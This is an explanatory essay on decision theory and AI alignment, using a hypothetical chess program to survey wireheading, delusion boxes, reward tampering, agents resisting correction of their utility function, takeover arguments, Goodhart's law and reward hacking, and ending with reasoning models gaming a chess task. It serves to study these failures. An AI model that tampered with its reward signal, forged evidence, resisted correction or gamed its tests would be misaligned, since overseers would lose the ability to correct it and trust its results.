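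In a later post, Schwarz compares such contests to a dinner at which the host gives causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists a choice between rotten meat and stale bread. He also cites a betting case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which causal theorists do better. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and a perfect predictor tells the agent beforehand whether she will win her bet. Either way, an evidential agent prefers the Red Sox bet, because its win is bigger and its loss smaller. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, Price and Ahmed object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages returns over the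 wrong set of acts, so the two sides again disagree about which cases to count.

In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) points out that for almost any two decision theories, one can invent a case where the first does better on average and another where the second does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. This excludes cases where a predictor scans people's brains and punishes those who follow a particular theory. It also answers the complaint in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that agents who follow functional decision theory would do badly if the government tortured them for their views. A reader of that paper replied that the same could happen to followers of any theory.

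But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory. The punishment depends only on what people do, but Fiona can never avoid it, while others can. Schwarz adds that causal theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

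### Judging acts and judging agents

The philosopher William MacAskill argues against functional decision theory with a case in which the agent knows exactly what each option will do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her note explains this. An agent following functional decision theory takes Left and burns, because if the agent's decision procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must choose the option with the best outcome when nothing is uncertain.

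Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a policy should be scored by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb. Always taking Right costs $100 each time. Always taking Left costs nothing, but the agent burns to death in one of every $10^{24}$ cases. Left therefore scores better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. Demski holds that a decision problem must include how agents come to be in it, and that agents should be judged on that whole process.

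MacAskill objected that using old probabilities looks absurd in ordinary life. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since discovered that you prefer hummus, you should order hummus. Demski agreed that you should. His standard lets agents learn in this way, because the best policy to choose in advance is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. The standard conflicts with ordinary updating only when someone else's prediction of what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another, as with the bomb.

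MacAskill thinks claims that functional agents "get the most utility" conflate two kinds of evaluation. In chess, checkmate is the standard for having won, but a player who thought only about that standard would do badly, so players rely on rules such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, he argues, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares find this split unattractive because they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas a causal agent who expects to face predictors would want to change how she makes decisions.

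Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision theory an engineer should build into an agent, but thinks the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. He also suggests changing what the agent cares about rather than its decision theory. In the twins' dilemma, suppose each twin values the total that the pair receives. If the other cooperates, cooperating brings the pair $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000. If the other defects, cooperating brings $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. Cooperation is now better either way, even for a causal agent. A strong sense of pride could similarly make refusing blackmail worthwhile. This solution is practical where designers can choose the measure of success, but it doesn't settle what a selfish agent should do, and Schwarz's own agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

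### Paying after the coin has landed

The best policy and the best act differ most sharply in a case from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a completely honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of this arrangement, and you will never meet Omega again.

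Scored before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100=4{,}950,$$

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Scored after tails, paying costs 100 and refusing costs nothing. Your utilities haven't changed, and nor have your beliefs about how Omega works. You have only learned how the coin landed. If you had known about the game in advance, you would have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing.

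According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents refuse to pay. Updateless decision theory picks the policy that looked best before any observation and sticks to it, so its followers pay. Demski prefers it to functional decision theory as a clear statement of the idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their own theory that chooses whole policies. Nesov asked whether handing over $100 for a benefit that exists only in another branch is "an example of winning". The slogan doesn't settle the question, because paying is the better policy but leaves the agent with less money.

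One reader imagined a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you might meet either of them, paying Omega is the better policy only when the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. The best policy therefore depends on which predictors are likely to exist, and people who favour paying can accept that.

A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays now gains $9,900 regardless of the toss, while someone who always refuses gains nothing. A causal theorist can still answer that, on any given toss, keeping the $100 doesn't affect whether you get the $10,000.

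*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions, and proposes reading these theories as accounts of commitment. That reading would fit MacAskill's distinction between acts and agents, and would leave open whether someone who faces Omega without having made a commitment should pay.

### If the procedure had answered differently

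Functional decision theory requires knowing what would be different if a fixed procedure gave another output. That is hard to define, because a procedure that returns "both boxes" for a given input does so as a matter of logic. Supposing that it returns "one box" is like supposing that 6,288 plus 1,048 is not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

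In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz points out that an agent who reasoned this way could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, and also that it would leave a million in it. If she keeps her basic arithmetic while supposing the falsehood, her probabilities become inconsistent, because the arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. She also needs to know whether supposing a different output for one problem changes the procedure's output for others.

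Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People also often have a fair idea of how others' predictions depend on their own choices. These are good reasons to hope for a solution, but they don't give programmers a rule they could write down.

Such a rule would also have to specify which other systems are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it performs the same calculation as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean, and he doubts that anything else determines this. He adds that a predictor may not need a model of the agent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than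 chance from nationality alone. Functional decision theory would then seem to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes.

The same difficulty arises for the chess program when its opponent lacks an exact copy of it. If the program's procedure had chosen the sharp line, an exact copy would have chosen it too. It is less clear what an older version with a slightly different evaluation function would have chosen, or what an opponent who had studied fifty of the program's past games would have expected. The program needs an answer before it can score the sharp line, and nobody has a general method for finding one.

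## Where the system looks to see whether it has succeeded

A chess program receives signals, such as camera images or messages from a server, and builds a world model from them. It can't apply its measure of success to the game itself. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that a utility function would ideally take the actual state of the world as input, but that this is impossible. Designers therefore have to apply the measure either to the signals or to the model.

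Three hypothetical chess programs play matches through a server. The first values a reward number that the server sends after each game: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The second values a displayed board that shows its opponent in checkmate. The third uses everything it has observed to estimate what has happened in the game, and values its opponent being in checkmate according to that estimate. In an ordinary match, all three try to win by playing good chess.

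Now suppose the programs can all change the server's software. The program that values the reward number can make the server send 1 after every game. The program that values the display gains nothing from this, but it can make the display show checkmate. The program that values the modelled game can predict that neither change would put the opponent's king in check, so neither improves its score.

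### Altering the signal

The program that values the reward number scores its safe line at 0.525 and its sharp line at 0.47. It then discovers a command that would make the server send 1 whatever happened on the board. Using the command scores 1, so the standard rule picks it. Even if the command had only a 60% chance of working, and a failed attempt forfeited the game, it would score 0.6, more than the safe line's 0.525. These scores stay the same even if the program knows that its designer wanted it to play chess.

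Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem with idealised planners modelled on AIXI. They add a "delusion box", a device that all of the agent's observations pass through and that the agent can program to change them. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may at first be unsure that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Ring and Orseau make an assumption that is as unfavourable to the box as possible: if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing, and not trying earns the full reward of 1. Using the box is then still better when

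$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.525 will use the box by the time it is 68% sure the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Being good at the task therefore delays tampering but doesn't prevent it.

They also consider an agent that can reach its goal only once and whose measure halves the value of success with each step of delay. The program that values the displayed board could work this way. If the box can show checkmate in one step and a real checkmate takes ten, the agent will try the box once it assigns a probability above $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%, to the box existing. To use the box, this agent has to cover up its view of the board, whereas the reward-maximiser replaces only the reward number and still sees everything else.

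An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeker, an agent that values learning about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because the box can't teach it anything about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them. Hibbard adds that the knowledge-seeker's measure is too specialised to be a general solution, since people want machines to do more than learn.

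### Six assumptions about advanced agents

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent trained on reward could never be sure that the reward stands for something else, as its designers might hope. Suppose a program receives a 1 after every win. One hypothesis is that winning produces the reward, and another is that the reward is simply the number the program receives, whatever caused it. Both fit every ordinary game. If the program once alters the number after a loss and receives a 1, only the second hypothesis still fits. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because any reward the program observes is a number it has received.

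The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended over the goal of controlling the signal.
4. An experiment to tell the two goals apart costs little by the standard of either.
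5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any contest it is possible to win, including a contest with people over control of its reward.

In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen claims that everyone would die if these assumptions held for a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans. Cohen is uncertain about the assumptions and assigns a probability to each.

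The assumption that the system has a wide range of actions fails for a program that can only submit legal chess moves. But it is hard to know that an interface allows nothing else, since a text box meant for moves may also accept commands. Whether the assumption about bias holds depends on the system's design. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes a machine that is rewarded when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and that may learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips instead. Several different sensors would be harder to fool at once, but the machine would then have to weigh their signals against each other.

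The main dispute is over whether the agent would pursue reward. One critic accepted that an advanced agent would think of the hypothesis about the signal, but asked which goals would drive the agent. A monk can predict that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, yet refuse them because they would pull him away from what he cares about now. A defender of the argument replied that if an agent uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, it is optimising reward, whatever its deeper motive. That reply works for an agent that keeps revising its goal to fit the rewards it observes, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such an agent.

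Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies and their concerns about them. One remedy is myopia, which means giving the agent a short planning horizon. Suppose the chess program would have to give up 20 games to take control of the server, and would score 1 in every game after that. Over $N$ games, tampering scores $N-20$ and playing scores $0.525N$. A program that plans 42 games ahead will play chess, and one that plans 43 games ahead will tamper. A short horizon removes the incentive to tamper only while tampering remains slow, and it also removes the incentive to make useful long-term investments.

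### Scoring the predicted world

Hibbard fixes this by applying the measure to the model. He illustrates the idea with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight and quiet, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He is judging his mental model of the dogs, not what he can currently see or hear. A delusion that made him picture happy dogs would stop him looking after them, so he has a reason to avoid it.

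Formally, the system learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$, which includes its own actions as well as its observations. It then scores each possible course of hidden events $z$ and averages:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Suppose a win has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0. If the display shows checkmate and, according to the model, the display is right 99% of the time, the program scores the position at 0.99. If the program commanded the display to show checkmate, that command is part of $h$. The image is then no evidence about the game, so the score stays at its earlier value, perhaps 0.1.

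One of Hibbard's examples shows why such a system would keep watching the world. The agent can observe a variable that is either true or false, and scores a point for correctly predicting its value at the next step. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that observes it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, averaging 0.875 points per step. An agent that overwrites its own observations has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

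The incentive comes from the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it would have no reason either to fake its observations or to avoid faking them. He describes his case as a demonstration by examples, not a proof that covers a broad class of agents.

The repair also depends on the quality of the model. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who tries to dry his hair with a pistol, mistaking it for a hair dryer, and shoots himself. Even an accurate model doesn't supply what the measure leaves out. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), a chess machine facing a stronger one may calculate that it should smash its rival.

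If the measure refers to what people value, the system can also raise its score by changing people, since they are part of the world it models. A program that scores results by its team captain's satisfaction could persuade the captain to enjoy losing. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a utility function that judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. The program would then judge the result by the values the captain held before the match. That removes the reward for changing him, but it also ignores any good reasons he may later have for changing his mind.

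Daniel Dewey proposed a related design in 2011, called a value learner. It starts with several possible utility functions and uses evidence to decide how much weight each deserves. With $P(U\mid h)$ as the weight of utility function $U$ after history $h$, the system maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The program that didn't know whether its team needed a win or only a draw expected 0.525 if it couldn't ask the captain and 0.685 if it could. If its rule for evidence accepted any message with the captain's name on it, the program could forge one saying that a draw was enough, and then expect 0.95. If the rule took account of who wrote the message, the forgery would change nothing and the program would still expect 0.525. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that a value learner judges actions by the utility function it will have afterwards, but that this doesn't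 allow ordinary wireheading, meaning seizing control of one's own reward. The fixed rule $P(U\mid h)$ determines which experiences may change the utility function. The designer therefore has to write a good rule for evidence instead of a good measure of success, and Petersen objects that this just moves most of the problem into writing that rule.

### Rewriting the measure

A program that can edit a server might also be able to edit itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess agent that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Would the agent use that command?

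The answer depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects 0.525 per game as it is. After the change it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so assume that it would lose every game. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three designs:

| Design | How it evaluates the future | Keep the measure | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever measure it will have then | 0.525 | 1 |
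| Ignorant | By its present measure, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Realistic | By its present measure, predicting how its behaviour will change | 0.525 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its measure of success. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might replace its measure by accident. The realistic agent keeps its measure because it predicts that its successor would otherwise play terrible chess, which is worth nothing by the agent's present measure. It doesn't need a rule against self-modification, and it can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

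Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind won't modify itself if it changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. They prove that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimally in the situations it reaches, however the agent breaks ties. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, but a real system might replace its measure because it misunderstood the command.

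The same reasoning makes a realistic agent resist correction. Suppose its designer decides that a draw should be worth a third of a win instead of half. The corrected program would play the sharp line, which scores only 0.47 by the present measure. Accepting the correction would lose the program 0.055 per game by that measure, so it has a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent may also stop itself from learning new values if learning them replaces its original utility function. A value learner avoids this because its present measure already includes the rule for learning.

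An agent that preserves its utility function may still tamper with the signal that the function evaluates. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out an agent altering the chessboard program to send high rewards. A realistic agent that values the reward number would refuse to replace its utility function with "always 1", because its successor might neglect to collect rewards, but it would still take over the server. *Reward Tampering Problems And Solutions In Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and Kumar, 2019) therefore treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems that need different solutions.

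### When the model's concepts change

A system that values events in its world model, and keeps the same measure of success, can still lose track of its goal as it learns more about the world. Suppose a designer wants a machine to make diamonds. The machine's world model treats atoms as basic objects and labels each with its element, so the designer writes a measure that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and adopts a more accurate model that tracks only those particles. Nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon". If the measure relies on that label, it counts no diamonds in any possible future, and every plan scores zero.

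The obvious fix is to count a nucleus with six protons as carbon. But about 1% of natural carbon has seven neutrons instead of the usual six, and the old model may never have distinguished the two kinds. The machine will use any carbon it finds if the new measure counts both, but it will spend effort on sorting if the measure counts only the lighter kind. Electrons also don't have definite positions in quantum physics, so being "bonded" becomes a matter of degree. The measure then needs a cut-off, and the machine will look for whatever meets it with the least effort.

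De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of objects and states in a model. In De Blanc's example, a machine has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining success only by incoming signals, as AIXI does, because the possible signals stay the same when the system's model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects that option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people care about, and the system may manipulate it.

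Instead, de Blanc translates the measure. Let $\phi(s_0\mid s_1)$ be the probability that state $s_1$ in the new model corresponds to state $s_0$ in the old one. The new state's utility is then the average utility of its old counterparts:

$$U_1(s_1)=\sum_{s_0}\phi(s_0\mid s_1)\,U_0(s_0).$$

To find $\phi$, a computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the first model's prediction. It also checks that the two models predict similar observations.

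De Blanc tried this on a machine that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, the new right-hand end corresponded almost certainly to the old one, so the machine kept its goal. The middle square of the five corresponded about equally to the second and third of the original four.

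The machine's goal would have been harder to translate if it had been to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's translation would give the five new squares utilities of about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the machine would go to the fourth square. That is right if the designer wanted it one step from the right-hand end, but it should stand on the third square if the designer wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model, so there was no basis in that model for choosing between them.

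De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The same difficulty arises from the start in Hibbard's model-based systems, because their designers must describe the goal before the system has learned its model. If nothing in the model matches the description, the system fails or keeps looking.

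Petersen argues that a designer who gives the machine a sample diamond and tells it to make more of the same still needs a definition, because even "maximize things like this" requires specifying what it is to be like the sample. A paperclip could resemble a sample paperclip in its history or in the dust particles on its surface. The designer would also have to specify whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or snaps as soon as anyone uses it. A diamond could likewise resemble the sample in its crystal structure, its size or its having formed underground. A more detailed model adds more possible resemblances.

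Petersen concludes that nobody could program all these details in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any such standard seems to be the real final goal. Petersen proposes using overall coherence as the standard, so that the machine would adjust its goal and its beliefs until they fitted together, much as people work out what they want. Coherence would rule out a measure that both required and prohibited the heavier kind of carbon, but it wouldn't determine whether to count that carbon, since either answer is consistent. To choose, the machine would need evidence of what its designer wanted the diamonds for and a reason to act on it.

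## What happens when an imperfect measure is pursued hard

Designers who can't write down everything they want usually settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result they care about. For example, a chess team might want a program that wins matches. Matches take a long time, so the team tests each candidate program on a set of puzzles and keeps the one with the highest score. This works well with ten ordinary candidates, since programs that solve more puzzles also tend to win more games. It works less well with a million, because a search that thorough will find whatever raises the puzzle score, whether or not it makes the program better at chess.

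This problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they act on, attributes the law to at least four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. A search can select options whose scores are too high by chance. It can reach extreme cases, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. It can act on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. And when a proxy matters, somebody has a reason to manipulate it.

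### Errors that a search selects

Let a program's puzzle score $S$ be its true strength $V$ plus an error $E$, which covers luck and anything peculiar to these puzzles. Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected strength of a program that scores $s$ is then

$$E[V\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

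A program that scores 4 has an expected strength of 2. Strength and error have the same distribution here and add up to 4, so on average each accounts for half.

A wider search increases the gap between score and strength. On average, the best of ten candidates has a score of about 2.2 and a strength of about 1.1, while the best of a million has a score of about 6.9 and a strength of about 3.4. The gap triples, but the team still gets a much better program from the wider search. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) accordingly finds only a very weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed.

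*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest of the four mechanisms to counter, because the team can use Bayesian statistics to work out how far to discount each score. Discounting changes the team's expectations, but it can change its choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one program scores 4 on a short test with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 on a long test with an error variance of 0.5. Their expected strengths are 1 and 2, so the team should choose the program with the lower score.

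### When very large errors are not rare enough

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1, and strength is still normal, programs that score at least 10 have an expected strength of about 0.2, and those that score at least 100 have about 0.02. Among the top scorers, expected strength now falls as the score rises. No program plays nearly well enough to score 100 on strength alone, so a score that high must come almost entirely from error and is almost no evidence of strength.

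Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options, which is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

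They apply this to language models that learn from human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E[U(\pi)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its starting point can't go far wrong, even if the reward contains errors.

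With heavy-tailed errors, a model can stay close to the original model and still get very high reward. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and scores a billion. If training makes such answers a thousand times more common, the average reward rises by about a million, while the divergence rises by about 0.006. (Changing a fair coin to one that always lands heads gives a divergence of 0.69.) The other 999 answers in every thousand are the same as before, so users have gained nothing.

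The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model and used one of them to score 16,000 passages from a language model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. That is fairly good evidence that errors in these two models had light tails, but little evidence about other sources of reward. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true value, which their reassuring theorems require.

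An upper limit on reward prevents a fault from adding an arbitrarily large amount, but it doesn't make a proxy safe. For example, no chess game can score more than 1, but a program that edits the result file gets that 1 every time.

### Extreme cases and neglected values

A search can also go wrong when the scores involve no luck. Every puzzle in the team's test contains a winning move, and often that move is a sacrifice. A program that sacrifices a piece whenever it can might do very well on the puzzles and lose most of its real games. If none of the first ten candidates plays like that, testing them won't warn the team about the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes extreme cases as harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated.

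Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse proxies that leave out something people value. Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four amounts. Attention is limited, so the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

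Suppose revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and none of them can fall below 0. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement quality, the two amounts in its proxy, utility rises until all four equal 5, which gives the maximum of 20. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The proxy has risen to 14.1, and utility has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than where it started. An engineer who checked the system only in the early stages would have seen both the proxy and utility rising.

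Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a neglected quality can fall far enough, maximising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. The theorem requires that utility can't stay above a given level while one of the amounts rises or falls without limit. If revenue could grow forever and always made up for lost well-being, the theorem would not apply. Designers can avoid the bad outcome by stopping the maximisation or changing the proxy as conditions change. In the example, they could stop when all four amounts reach 5, or switch to a proxy that rewards diversity once it has become scarce.

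An omission can also be harmless. AlphaGo's measure left out the margin of victory, and the program still won its games.

### Broken links and manipulation

In a database of past games, an opening may have a high win rate only because strong players like it. A program that adopts the opening for its win rate will not become stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

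The fourth mechanism needs somebody who gains from a misleading score. A supplier who knows which puzzles the team uses could train a program on those puzzles alone. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this mechanism as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. Some universities, for example, reject their best applicants to look more selective. The system under test can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not cover this possibility because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and it warns that its findings might no longer hold once models are.

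### How rarely a proxy is safe

How good would a proxy have to be before a designer could safely let a system pursue it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict standard. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true measure rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with $J_1$ for the true measure and $J_2$ for the proxy, there must be policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

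$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true measure.

A chess team might care about its ordinary tournament score but reward its program only for wins. This proxy treats draws and losses alike, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. It can still rank gambles in the wrong order. The safe line has an expected tournament score of 0.525 and the sharp line 0.47, but under the proxy they are worth 0.10 and 0.42, so the program chooses the sharp line.

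Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the system can choose freely among randomised policies. The only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true measure does and those that give every policy the same score. The chess case shows why. The safe line is worth the same as a gamble with a 52.5% chance of winning and otherwise a loss by the true measure, but only a 10% chance by the proxy. Any gamble in between, such as one with a 30% chance of winning, is worse than the safe line by the true measure and better by the proxy. The two measures could avoid this only by giving the same percentage for every policy, and then they would rank all policies identically. The same conflict appears even among policies that are nearly the best by the proxy.

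Safe simplifications exist when the system has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each room equally. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom is safe. It may skip the kitchen, but no change that increases its reward makes the owner worse off. Rewarding it for only the attic is not safe, because it would earn more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

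The standard is stricter than a designer needs. Under it, a proxy for washing dishes fails because some policy that leaves the dishes dirty might solve climate change, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking in practice. They cite an earlier experimental study in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

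*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test based on ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. By this test, the recommendation system is not reward hacking at its halfway point, but it is by the end.

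### Plans that nobody thought of

A designer normally judges a proxy by imagining what a system would do with it. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* explains why this is unreliable. The designer considers some options, sees that the one scoring highest on the proxy is also good, and concludes that the proxy is safe. But the machine searches a larger set of options and finds a higher-scoring one that the designer never considered. In Arbital's example, somebody tells a machine to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, but the machine can produce far more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into tiny smiling faces.

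In a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more sophisticated goal for an AI, which was to improve how well it could compress the data from its senses. Finding a pattern lets the machine describe the same data more briefly, so Schmidhuber expected it to do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied that it would instead build devices that encrypted long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then revealed the key. An encrypted stream looks random and won't compress until the machine has the key, after which a very short description is enough. The machine would achieve a huge gain in compression this way without learning anything about the universe.

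Arbital suggests that people miss such options because, when they think about how to reach a goal, they look for methods they themselves would like. Testing may not reveal the options either if the machine can't carry them out during development.

When a designer forbids a bad plan, the system usually switches to a similar one, because plans that resemble the best plan tend to score almost as well. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose that editing the result file would give the chess program a score of 1, asking another program to edit it would give 0.98, and playing the safe line would give 0.525. If the designer adds a large penalty for editing the file, the program asks another program to do it. A second penalty would rule out that plan too, but the measure would still favour an edited file, and another way of getting one might score 0.97.

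Arbital suggests listing the plans a machine may use instead of those it may not. For a chess program, the list could contain only legal moves. For a machine with more varied work, the designer would have to approve a much wider range of plans without including a bad one, and the machine couldn't use any good plan that nobody had thought of.

### Language models that game their tests

Specification gaming means meeting a stated measure of success in a way its author did not intend. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues studied it in reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text before they answer. They told the models to win against a chess engine, and some exploited the set-up instead of relying on their play.

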